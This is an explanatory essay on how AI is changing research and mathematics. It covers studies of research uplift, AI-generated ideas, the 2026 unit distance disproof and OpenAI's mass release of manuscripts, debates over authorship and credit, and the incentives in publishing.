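Everyone in the study used AI, so the study cannot measure how much AI helped. But two designers with little background in data science handed in complete notebooks, which they could hardly have done alone in half an hour. The agent supplied the skill to build a model, as the levelling explanation predicts, but not the skill to recognize that the model was worthless.

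Skill at using AI may be partly separate from knowledge of the subject. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), a trial in education, found that students' grades and prior knowledge did not determine who gained from AI. Novices gained more than others, but only if they were good at questioning a model, filtering its answers and checking them. If the same is true of research, some of today's weaker researchers will overtake stronger colleagues who use AI badly.

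### Research ideas from AI

Expert judgement ought to matter most in choosing what to study. In an experiment with 104 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, experts rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel than ideas from human specialists, without knowing which was which. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) explains that the comparison was uneven because the AI system generated and filtered many ideas while each person contributed one.

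Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then gave 43 researchers one of those ideas each to carry out, 24 from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 from people. Each researcher spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper, and 58 reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
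|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their lead because their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures, although the final difference between the two groups was too small to be sure of with 43 projects. People spent about 19 hours less on the AI ideas, which may have lowered their scores somewhat, but reviewers rated the code for both groups equally good.

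The study also weakens the selection explanation. Reviewers' scores for proposals were mostly poor predictors of scores for the finished work, and the AI ideas that looked most exciting as proposals tended to turn out less exciting. If experienced reviewers cannot tell from a proposal which idea will work, a strong researcher may have little advantage in choosing among a model's suggestions until someone has run at least a small test. Strong researchers may be better at designing that test or at giving up on an idea early.

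Models have improved a great deal since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer evidence covers more fields. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 26 models propose hypotheses for problems taken from recent preprints, and collected usable ratings of them from 5,259 of the preprints' authors. Models that reason before answering produced hypotheses as varied as those of the human authors, while simpler chat models tended to produce hypotheses that resembled one another. All the models were much less likely than people to predict no effect, although people did so in only 0.8% of papers.

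Senior scientists were less willing than junior scientists to pursue the AI's hypotheses, even though both groups rated them about equally novel, feasible and likely to be true. This may be prejudice, but it could also be because senior scientists already have more good ideas than time, so a new idea helps them only as much as it improves on the one they would otherwise pursue. Either way, if the strongest researchers use fewer of a model's ideas, they will gain less from them. Scientists of all ranks preferred hypotheses close to their own work, so the AI's ideas may not take them far from it.

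*Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) compared students who developed proposals with AI and students who worked only with each other. The 35 teams wrote 70 one-page proposals, including first drafts and revisions. Human reviewers rated the AI-assisted proposals 0.04 points higher on a five-point scale, plus or minus about a third of a point. Across both groups, a week of revision raised ratings by 0.18 points. The two groups answered the same question in only one case out of 20, so the comparison is loose. The baseline is still interesting because the alternative to AI was a human partner.

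GPT-4.1 gave the AI-assisted proposals a lead of 0.18 points, more than four times the lead human judges gave them. Bao and colleagues similarly found that AI judges scored AI hypotheses well above the authors' own for novelty. A study that relies on AI judges can therefore find an uplift that human experts would not see.

Ideas also seem to be the weaker part of research that AI does by itself. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) finds that AI-written economics papers trail human ones by 2.23 standard deviations on idea quality and 0.90 on execution. In the terms of the invented table, AI is improving faster at analysis than at judgement. Once it overtakes researchers at analysis, that would make it more useful to those who have judgement of their own.

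### How far the floor and the ceiling have moved

AI has made it easier for weaker researchers to produce finished work. People with little training can now hand in a complete analysis, and less established authors act on criticism they might not otherwise have received. The preprint data agree, since output grew most among authors who probably find English hardest. There is much weaker evidence that these researchers' work has become more correct. ChatGPT did not help teams find serious errors in 2024, and most participants in the 2026 study trained a model that could not perform its intended task. As agents get better at avoiding such mistakes, weaker researchers' work should become more correct too, and nobody will need special skill to benefit.

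None of these experiments could have detected an improvement in the best work, because their tasks had a top score or a short time limit, or asked for a proposal rather than a discovery. The open mathematical problems that AI has solved in 2026 are much stronger evidence that the best work in a field can improve, but the solutions came from a laboratory's own model and do not show how much a strong or a weak mathematician would gain from using it. There is no good evidence from research that AI mostly helps the best scientists, a claim the withdrawn preprint made famous, or that the best scientists gain nothing.

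A direct test would sort researchers by ability before giving half of them AI. Huang, Long and Pi (2025) registered a trial with this design in *The Impact of Generative AI on Research Productivity*. It sorts participants by their scores on writing and literature-search tests, then measures how innovative their work is and how fast they produce it. To learn whether AI raises the limit of what the best researchers can do, such a trial would also need problems that its best participants usually fail to solve, months in which to attempt them, and researchers willing to go without AI for that long. Trials with software developers have already struggled to find participants willing to work without it.

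## The unit distance problem and the question of authorship

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its unreleased models had settled a geometry problem that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Outside mathematicians had already checked the proof, and at least two of them said they would have accepted it for a leading journal without hesitation. The argument that followed was mostly about the paper's author line, which read only "OpenAI".

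### Pairs of points one unit apart

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat sheet. Four points can have five such pairs, if they form a rhombus made of two equilateral triangles. Nine points in a row, spaced one unit apart, have 8 pairs, and a three-by-three grid with the same spacing has 12. A large grid of n points has about 2n.

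Erdős found that a finer grid gives more pairs of points one unit apart. If the spacing is 1/√5, two points are one unit apart whenever they are a knight's move apart in chess. A point well inside the grid has eight such partners, so a grid of n points has nearly 4n pairs. A spacing of 1/√65 gives 16 partners, because 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways (64 + 1 and 49 + 16), and a spacing of 1/√1,105 gives 32. But those 32 partners are about 33 grid steps away, so the gain appears only in a much larger grid. With the best spacing for each n, Erdős got about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for a constant c. The term c/log log n shrinks towards zero very slowly as n grows.

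In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that n points in the plane determine at most n^(1 + C/log log n) unit distances, for some constant C. Later he often stated a weaker version, that the exponent tends to 1 as n grows, and he eventually offered $500 for a proof or disproof. Most specialists believed the conjecture, although the best upper bound anyone had proved, of order n^(4/3), dates from 1984.

OpenAI's model disproved both versions. OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* proves that there is a fixed δ > 0 such that, for infinitely many n, n points can have at least n^(1+δ) unit pairs.

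### What an explicit exponent adds

The theorem guarantees that δ exists but does not give its value. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by nine mathematicians, proves an explicit value of about 6.24 × 10^−38. One of the nine, Will Sawin of Princeton, then sharpened every step of the argument and reached 0.014114 in his own paper, *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026).

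Ignoring constant factors, a set of n points has n^δ unit pairs per point. With Sawin's δ, this number reaches 2 at around 2 × 10^21 points, but with the companion paper's δ, it doesn't reach 2 until n has about 5 × 10^36 digits.

The new arrangements do not beat a grid at any size one could draw. Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, that Erdős's constant c can be close to log 2, or about 0.69. At 10^100 points the grid's extra exponent is therefore about 0.13, far above the 0.014 of Sawin's arrangements. On this rough calculation, Sawin's arrangements overtake the grid only when n has around 10^21 digits. The discovery concerns how the count grows in the long run, which is what Erdős had asked about.

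The day after OpenAI's announcement, a contributor to an Erdős problems forum reused Sawin's argument with better parameters from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and more than doubled δ to 0.0318, according to the public table *Erdős unit distance exponent*. By about 25 May, a mathematician working with the same chatbot had raised it to 0.0358. These improvements appeared as forum posts and comments, and a competent person with a chatbot subscription could find some of them in a day.

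### How the construction works

Erdős's grid consists of the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. A prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, such as 5, 13 or 17, splits in this grid into two mirror-image factors, as in 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Choosing one factor for each of several primes and multiplying them gives a grid point at a fixed distance from zero. Each further prime doubles the choices, so 5, 5 × 13 and 5 × 13 × 17 give 8, 16 and 32 partners at that distance. But each further prime is also larger and needs a larger grid, so the gain in the exponent fades.

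The model fixed the list of primes and enlarged the number system instead. It used a sequence of number fields, which are extensions of the ordinary fractions, whose size f grows without limit. In each field, every one of t chosen primes splits into f mirror-image pairs instead of one, so there are 2^(tf) ways to choose. Factorization is less well behaved in these fields, and only some of the choices give a usable number. The class number measures how badly factorization fails, and it limits the loss:

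usable numbers ≥ 2^(tf) ÷ class number

Each number has f coordinates, and each coordinate is a point in the plane. The proof takes the points in a bounded region of this larger space and keeps only their first coordinates, which are all different. The usable numbers have length exactly 1 in every coordinate, so two points that differ by one of them end up one unit apart in the plane.

As f increases, the number of partners per point and the number of points, n, both grow exponentially, so the number of partners per point grows as a fixed power of n. For example, if each step in f doubled the partners per point and multiplied the points by 1,000, each point would have about n^0.1 partners, since 1,000^0.1 is about 2.

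The argument needs infinitely many fields in which the same primes split while the class number stays small enough. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich developed the theory of such infinite towers of fields in the 1960s, and Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna later found a way to make chosen primes split in every field of a tower. In the model's version, the logarithm of the gain grows like ℓ² for a parameter ℓ, while the logarithm of the loss grows only like ℓ log ℓ, so a large enough ℓ works. Sawin noticed that a single splitting prime is enough, and the companion paper uses the prime 101.

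### Who did what

An AI wrote the problem statement, the internal model produced the proof in a single run, and an AI grader marked it as probably correct before any person studied it. Sawin writes that, at OpenAI, Lijie Chen ran the model and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the result. OpenAI's staff then reorganized the proof with AI help and added references and explanations. OpenAI solicited the companion paper, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. That paper contains a shorter proof and a commentary by each of the nine mathematicians.

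How much the model added is harder to say. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, thinks that to find the counterexample, a person would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, persist with other number fields, and know the theory of towers well. Persisting was the unlikely step because, as Sawin explains, the natural generalization, a larger grid in some other fixed field, gives Erdős's bound again, so there is no sign that changing the field will help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of using fields of growing size, but he found them "very scary" to work with.

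Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the right experts, assembled a month earlier and told to look for a counterexample, would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's. She adds that without the model's proof nobody would have had a reason to assemble them. She made this estimate in hindsight, and Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished. If she is right, much of the contribution lay in searching where specialists saw no reason to look. OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems, so an unpromising search took little extra effort. Wood also points out that we cannot tell from one success how often AI systems have produced false proofs.

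Anthropic's model Claude Mythos then produced a separate disproof. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, isolated copies of the model worked on the problem, one copy summarized their ideas, and further copies continued from the summary. Claude Opus 4.7 prepared the published version. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, called the result "a bit worse" than OpenAI's. In Tao's account, it yields n^(1 + c/log log log n) pairs. That beats every bound of the form Erdős proposed in 1946, but the extra exponent still shrinks to zero as n grows, so the construction doesn't refute his weaker conjecture. Mythos reportedly found OpenAI's solution as well. Because Anthropic's disproof came second, it earns little credit under the usual convention of priority, but it suggests that OpenAI's lead over its closest competitor was short.

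### A company as the author

In Computational Complexity's *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch named Chen, Sellke and Sawhney, and suggested in a comment that perhaps they should have been the authors. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, replied that this was "truly an openai-wide achievement". He argued that a great deal of work goes into a model that can produce such a proof, and that it is inappropriate to single out the people at the end of the process. Gasarch deferred to him.

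Bubeck has a good argument against naming only three people, but it could also support naming several hundred. Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Gasarch, agreed with Bubeck about this paper and looked to physics for a precedent. The author line of the Higgs boson paper reads "ATLAS Collaboration", and the members' names appear at the end. Fortnow wrote on the blog that if OpenAI publishes its proof, it should likewise list everyone who worked on the model, with at least one corresponding author to handle the legal matters in COPE's rule against AI authors.

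The comparison is imperfect because ATLAS built its detector for particle physics, whereas OpenAI's model was general-purpose, and most of the people who trained it had probably never thought about unit distances. If building the model makes them authors of this proof, it is unclear why they aren't authors of everything else the model writes.

Fortnow avoids that conclusion by treating a model as a tool once the public can use it. A researcher who solves a problem with such a model, even with one prompt, should disclose its role but need not name its maker. Researchers outside OpenAI, for example, ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same problem for 15 rounds without internet access. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that the model independently arrived at the central design of OpenAI's proof in a 22-page draft. The researchers knew by then that a counterexample existed, which Timothy Gowers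 counts as the first hint an expert would have needed. Under Fortnow's rule, they could sign the draft without naming Google.

Under this rule, the same model given the same prompt would make OpenAI the author before release and a stranger the author afterward, even though the model did the same thing. The rule makes more sense if it is about control. While the model was private, only OpenAI could choose the problem, run the model and decide whether to publish. After release, the user does all three. The user's name then records who chose the problem and answers for the result, but it is weak evidence of mathematical skill, since anyone else could have typed the prompt.

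Authorship is even harder to assign when people build on a company's result. When a paper improves a new bound, mathematicians often merge it with the original paper. Fortnow doesn't expect Sawin and OpenAI to merge theirs, and the best author line he could think of for a merged paper was "Sawin and OpenAI".

### The Leiden Declaration and the objection to OpenAI's position

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) appeared on 2 June, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. It grew out of a conference in Leiden in September 2025, and a working group of sixteen spent eight months writing it. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and it has 4,445 signatories.

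The text says authors should disclose which tools they used. They should also actively try to find and credit the sources behind an AI's ideas, and say so in the paper when they cannot. It holds authors alone responsible for the correctness of a proof and the completeness of its citations. On authorship, it states, "Credit and responsibility continue to belong to humans within the mathematical community".

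The unit distance proof shows why the drafters worry about sources. The model's original answer relies on the tower method without mentioning Hajir, Maire or Ramakrishna. OpenAI's staff credited them while editing the paper, but the reference list omits Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, who had used a similar counting argument for a different purpose. Wood says mathematicians would assume that a person who left out such work didn't know about it. A model is in some sense familiar with all of it, so that excuse does not apply. Victor Wang asks whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna expected an AI company to derive "headline results" from their papers. Fortnow would cite the mathematicians whose work went into a model's training but not list them as authors.

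Some mathematicians refused to sign the Declaration because they think an AI system that generates a valid proof can deserve authorship. Michael Harris of Columbia University, a member of the working group, answers on his blog that the clause on human authorship is a political statement and doesn't follow from an abstract definition of an author. When OpenAI presented ten later results in mathematics and computer science, it expressed respect for the signatories but argued against listing people as the authors of a proof that came wholly from an AI. In its view, that would give a false picture of how much the system did and of what counts as real intellectual work by people. The company accepted responsibility for the proofs' correctness and attributed the mathematical arguments to its system.

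In *Quick clarification on authorship*, on Silicon Reckoner, Harris calls this a blatant contradiction of the Declaration. He quotes an unnamed co-author of the Declaration, who finds it "very clever and extremely political" for OpenAI to take all the responsibility and none of the credit. The objection is that credit and responsibility belong together, and that a company that gives up credit on behalf of its staff weakens everyone else's claim to credit. But OpenAI gives up less than it seems to, because attributing a proof to its system advertises the system.

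Harris also cites the rules of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, which require each author to be an identifiable human who has made a substantial intellectual contribution and takes full responsibility for the work. The ACM does not currently permit collective authorship, so "OpenAI" could not be listed as an author in one of its journals.

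These rules need not force anyone to make a false claim. The ACM counts analysing the work, together with drafting or revising the manuscript, as a contribution. OpenAI's staff analysed and rewrote the proof, so some of them could probably be named as authors while stating that a model found the argument. OpenAI's objection applies most strongly to people who claim the discovery as their own, and its paper already has a section on the model's role.

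Taking responsibility for correctness may also become easier. A computer has checked the unit distance proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can verify line by line. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line version that assumes only two established theorems, which the team checked by hand against the original publications. Such software cannot check whether a paper credits the right people, so somebody still has to take responsibility for that.

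Readers of Harris's post disagreed with one another. One argued that whoever takes credit for a publication's good points should also take the blame for its bad ones, and doubted that AI companies would accept liability for everything their models produce. Another wanted the ACM to allow an AI as a co-author, with the human authors responsible for its share of the work. This reader saw no contradiction in respecting the Declaration and disagreeing with it.

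### The student who forwards emails

Fortnow's thought experiment is a useful test of these positions. In it, a professor and a student co-author a paper, and ChatGPT turns out to have done the student's half of the work.

If a released model is a tool, the professor is the sole author and discloses the model's role. The Leiden Declaration and the ACM rules lead to the same result. The ACM rules would exclude ChatGPT because it isn't human, OpenAI because it is a collective, and the student for lack of an intellectual contribution. Under the Declaration, the professor would also have to look for the sources of ChatGPT's ideas. Since the professor must answer for the whole paper, it matters whether anyone has checked the half that came back by email.

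Bubeck's argument for collective credit fits this case badly. A great deal of work went into ChatGPT too, so by his reasoning OpenAI's staff would have a claim to half the professor's paper. Bubeck was discussing an internal model and has not asked for such credit, but his argument doesn't rule out the claim without Fortnow's distinction between private and released models.

OpenAI's principle covers only proofs that a system generates entirely, so here the professor's name would stay, with a note on what ChatGPT supplied. If the professor's emails had contained only the problem, OpenAI's principle would leave the proof with no human author, while Fortnow would still let the professor sign. The reader who wants AI co-authors would list the professor and ChatGPT in both cases. That would remove the discomfort of signing alone, but it would name an author that nobody can hold accountable.

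Everyone would remove the student, which makes it harder to defend Gasarch's suggestion that the three OpenAI employees should have been authors. Chen gave a model a problem that an AI had written out, which resembles what the student did, although Chen may have done more than the published accounts describe. Sellke and Sawhney checked the answer, which the student did not do. If the student had found and repaired a gap in one of ChatGPT's replies before sending it on, the professor would have had good reason to keep the student's name on the paper.

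## OpenAI's 722 manuscripts and the race to publish in mathematics

In May, OpenAI announced the unit distance proof on its own, with nine outside mathematicians to explain it. On 6 October 2026 it posted 722 manuscripts at once, all by a model it had not released. The papers fall into 372 families, each about one open problem. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. On average, a result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT on its Pro setting.

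### What OpenAI released

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count, in *On mass-produced math*, that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The claimed full solutions cover about 234 problems, or 6% of the 4,000. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which machines can often find by searching. Most of the others are general proofs.

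Leech and colleagues estimate that the computing cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result, excluding failed attempts. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the 17 attempts per solved problem cost OpenAI $1,700 to $17,000. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had put the tokens behind ten earlier solutions at roughly $2,000. The mathematician Benjamin Collas objected in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) that such a figure covers the successful attempts but not the rest of the search. Even $17,000 is far less than a university pays a mathematician for the years such a problem could take.

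Four days after the release, 42% of the results had a complete proof in Lean. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) later put the share of papers with such proofs at about 45%. Lean checks that a proof is valid, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem.

On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on the same construction. Retraction Watch reports that the company also revised 14 others, and that the Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend expects people to find more errors. Many of the papers build on one another, so a mistake in one can affect others. For example, the paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, depends on two other results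 from the release.

The papers name no human authors. Each has its own citation block, and OpenAI keeps every earlier version public. It published the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results. A week earlier, an advisory group of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study had asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. The group also asked them to stop testing hard problems on private models, which it said risked "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field".

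### How mathematicians and conferences responded

Many mathematicians were astonished at first. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said a human would have earned "an instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics, for one of the proofs, according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026). In *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of short responses on the blog Proofs and Prompts, the group theorist Xiaolei Wu wrote that the list contained almost all the major open problems in group theory.

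Henry Wilton, who cared about more than a dozen of the problems, gave one of the angriest responses. He regards open problems as a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries and use to measure progress. "The value they have is the value we have given them," he wrote. He objected that OpenAI named no authors, sent nothing to journals and did not explain how it had chosen the problems. He expects the checking alone to take months.

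The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote the next day, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), that people apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. One of them settles the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems even a good approximate answer is hard to compute. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for many years. She found the paper so badly written that it was "impossible to read" without AI help.

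The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release and said mathematicians had not asked for this work. Aaronson calls the demand that nobody use AI on open problems untenable. He argues that anyone may try to solve a mathematical problem, and that a ban would be unenforceable once everyone with a subscription has the same abilities.

OpenAI did not submit the papers, so no journal editor had to accept or reject them. Editors and conference chairs were already struggling with submissions from other people. In *On AI Disclosures* (2026), William Kretschmer describes his work on the program committee of SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms, which received about 50% more submissions than expected. Of the 42 papers he handled, at least 12 were weak and relied heavily on AI. He could dismiss half of those at a glance, but one of the others got good scores from experts who had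 read only its polished opening pages and not its later proofs, which had no substance. One team admitted that it had never read its own submission and had sent it in as an experiment.

SODA required authors to disclose AI use, but the rule was vague and authors who broke it rarely faced a penalty. Kretschmer wants detailed disclosure to be mandatory. By December, the organizers of FOCS, another leading conference in theoretical computer science, were surveying the field on how the conference should change.

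### What a solved problem shows about its solver

Solving an old open problem used to be clear evidence of skill, even to a hiring committee that couldn't follow the proof. If specialists had failed at it for thirty years, whoever solved it had gone beyond the baseline. Now a problem may have stayed open only because nobody has given it to a strong enough model, so solving it is weaker evidence of skill, as in the operating-theatre example.

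The October results did not immediately raise the baseline, since only OpenAI could use the model. Wu had tried one of the solved problems many times with ChatGPT without success. But mathematicians choose problems years ahead. Suppose that every six months a new generation of models solves 9% of the problems still open, about the share on which OpenAI's model made progress. A doctoral student who picks one of these problems would then have a 53% chance of a model solving it within four years. The assumptions are crude, but the estimate shows why Henry Bradford, another contributor to the blog's collection, worries that bright young people will no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft.

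A public list of the roughly 3,600 problems on which OpenAI's model made no progress would also be informative. A person who solved one would have done something the model could not do in a few hours, so the list would restore part of the measure that Wilton values, at least until a newer model is released.

### A doctoral student's three weeks

Eleven days before the release, Amit Harlev, a doctoral student in applied mathematics at Cornell, described the pressure on authors in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (2026). The number of papers posted to arXiv each month has almost doubled since 2025 in the most affected parts of mathematics, including combinatorics, and algebraic geometry seems to be following. Harlev does not know how many of the extra papers are worthless and how many exist because people now solve problems faster, but he points out that referees have to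 deal with both.

His own field is queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. At a conference in early June, most people thought AI could not yet solve interesting problems in the field, and he largely agreed. Then OpenAI's GPT-5.6 proved a well-known conjecture for him from a single prompt. The Kingman bound, from the 1960s, gives an upper limit on the average wait in a queue with one server. The conjecture extends it to several servers, as in a bank where one line feeds ten tellers.

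Harlev also used AI to solve what he calls a significant open problem in queueing. He checked the proof and then spent three weeks with his advisor reworking it until the argument flowed naturally and the new ideas stood out. Partway through, he began to worry that someone else would publish first.

He had good reason to worry. Suppose only one other group is working on a problem and will need ten years on average to solve it. The chance that it finishes in any given three weeks is about 0.6%, so a careful author can take the time to write. If instead 50 people are trying the same problem with a public model, and each would need a year on average, the chance that at least one finishes in those three weeks is 94%.

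### The publishing dilemma

Harlev calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everybody worse off, and credits an August essay by Ruodu Wang with a fuller treatment. In an invented example, Ana and Ben can both solve the same 12 open problems with a model. Each can write clear papers, or rush and finish them in half the time. Whoever publishes a solution first earns one point. Each also gains half a point from every clear paper the other writes, because it is a pleasure to read and easy to build on.

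| | Ben writes well | Ben publishes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Ana writes well | Ana 9, Ben 9 | Ana 4, Ben 10 |
| Ana publishes fast | Ana 10, Ben 4 | Ana 6, Ben 6 |

If both write well, each solves six problems and learns from six clear papers, for 6 + 3 = 9 points. If only Ana publishes fast, she solves eight problems and learns from Ben's four papers, for 10 points, while Ben gets 4. Publishing fast is better for Ana whatever Ben does, since 10 beats 9 and 6 beats 4. The same is true for Ben, so both publish fast and get 6 points each.

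AI made this temptation much larger. Suppose finding a proof used to take a year and writing it well took another month. Skipping the good writing then saved an author only about 8% of the time. With those numbers, Ana would gain only 0.12 points, instead of a full point, by rushing while Ben wrote well, and pride in a well-written paper could easily outweigh that. When a model finds the proof in an afternoon, skipping the good writing saves nearly all the time the paper would take.

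A careful author who holds back therefore loses a great deal and changes little for anyone else. In *Slow Maths* (2026), Isabelle Gallagher, who heads the French Mathematical Society, calls AI a kind of doping. She traces the race for publication to habits older than AI, such as large prizes for a few people and admiration for long publication lists. Athletes who might prefer a clean race also dope when they expect their rivals to, although sport has drug tests and there is no way to test a finished theorem for AI.

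In *Fast math/slow math* (2026), Benjamin Antieau compares careful mathematics to the slow food movement. He also thinks mathematicians cannot expect to keep their place in society unless they use every available tool on its large problems. A slow-food restaurant can charge more for its cooking, but a mathematician who spends three weeks on a proof earns no more credit than one who posts the first draft.

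### Incentives that would change the outcome

One remedy is for hiring committees and journals to give extra credit for each clear paper. If this bonus is more than half a point, Ana does better by writing well whatever Ben does. If it is between a sixth of a point and half a point, she does better by writing well only if she expects Ben to do the same. A bonus in this lower range can sustain good writing but can't start it, so public commitments matter.

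Harlev asks for such commitments. He wants hiring committees to say in this year's job advertisements which activities they will value, and journals to say which contributions they want now that AI can prove theorems. He would let each organization choose for itself, because he thinks the matter is too urgent to wait for the whole discipline to agree. Small journals can commit first, but authors looking for jobs will still consider what most hiring committees reward.

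Limits on submissions, like those at machine-learning venues, work differently. If Ana and Ben could each publish only six papers, working fast and writing well would earn them the same points, so neither would have an incentive to write well.

Mathematicians could also establish priority for a discovery before publishing the paper that explains it. Harlev could have posted a bare proof, checked in Lean, on the first day and published the readable version three weeks later. This would remove the fear of losing priority, but it would also let people claim problems and never explain the solutions. The practice would work only if whoever wrote the explanation got substantial credit, even when somebody else had posted the proof.

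In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT expect the profession to abandon an "ownership culture" built on priority and publication records. They propose relying more on talks, discussions, oral examinations and mentoring when hiring. A candidate who has only forwarded a model's output will struggle to discuss it at length, as some of the authors Shah interviewed at TMLR did. But such conversations take hours, so a department with hundreds of applicants could hold them only with a shortlist, which it would probably still choose by publications.

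### VP versus VNP and the value of being first

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson reported in a post that month called *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The question, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. It can be stated in terms of two numbers calculated from a square table of entries, the determinant and the permanent. The permanent is the determinant with every minus sign turned into a plus. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate determinants of very large tables, but the proofs show that no method using only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent.

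By convention, Anthropic has priority by a few hours, but that lead is weak evidence of who solved the problem first. A company can hold a finished proof until it has a good write-up, or rush it out on hearing that a rival is close. Both proofs come with Lean versions, so neither is needed to confirm the other. OpenAI's proof adds something mainly if it uses a different argument that people can apply elsewhere.

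By the formula for contribution, Anthropic contributed almost nothing relative to OpenAI, which finished on the same day. It contributed much more relative to everyone outside the two companies, because specialists had failed for nearly fifty years. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the convention of priority uses only the one with the nearest rival.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale to anyone who solves a problem with a public model. If one rival would need ten years on average, the first solver brings the result forward by about ten years. If 50 rivals would each need one year on average, the next solution arrives about a week later. Giving the first solver all the credit made some sense when the wait for the next solution was long, but when the wait is a week, it rewards rushing and gives people little for anything they add to the result.

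Rumours can shorten the wait further. Before OpenAI announced its proof on the Navier–Stokes equations in September, it had heard that the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster were making progress. It decided to join in, which upset some of their colleagues. In *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of the University of Oxford does not excuse OpenAI's conduct, but he says that people pursued one another's ideas long before AI, and that he thinks twice before discussing his own projects. Knowing that a solution is within reach is valuable, and whoever supplies that knowledge usually gets no credit. Prizes make the question of priority more pressing because someone has to receive the money.

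### What mathematicians expect to stay scarce

In an online discussion among Lean users in November 2025, Terence Tao argued that a traditional proof offers more than its text (Zulip Chat Archive, *Discussion*, 2025). A mathematician gains understanding by trying several strategies, reading the literature and learning from failed attempts, and some of that understanding reaches readers through choices such as notation or the order of the argument. A machine's proof can be correct and lack all of that. Another participant replied that AI systems can store every failed attempt, whereas people forget theirs. Tao agreed that such records had been useful in his own work and were at times more interesting than the final results. By that standard, OpenAI held back part of what it had produced when it published summaries of the model's attempts at only ten problems.

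Tao also expects large collaborations in which people do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work, according to a June IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Willison (2026). Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave a reason for such a division in The Washington Post (2026), saying that models lack "broader agendas" and do not see why a problem matters to a larger program.

In *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026), Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto imagines a library that contains every possible proof. He thinks mathematicians who entered it would get straight to work, because their job is to understand things, and he said his own job "wouldn't even change at all". He may be right about the work itself, but it is unclear who would pay for it, since universities have mostly hired and promoted people for new theorems and the library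 would already contain every proof.

Collas makes a similar argument about funding. He calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematics and human understanding its product. Universities pay for the residue because they can count it, and AI is driving the cost of producing it towards zero. In August he wrote that no system yet chose which definitions are worth making, though he knows of nothing that would prevent one from doing so. Even then, he argues, people will have to recognize that a choice is good. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), Mark Braverman of Princeton asks mathematicians to stop wondering, as spectators, what will happen to their subject. Aaronson, who published the essay on his blog, summarizes its theme as people imposing their will about which mathematics is interesting.

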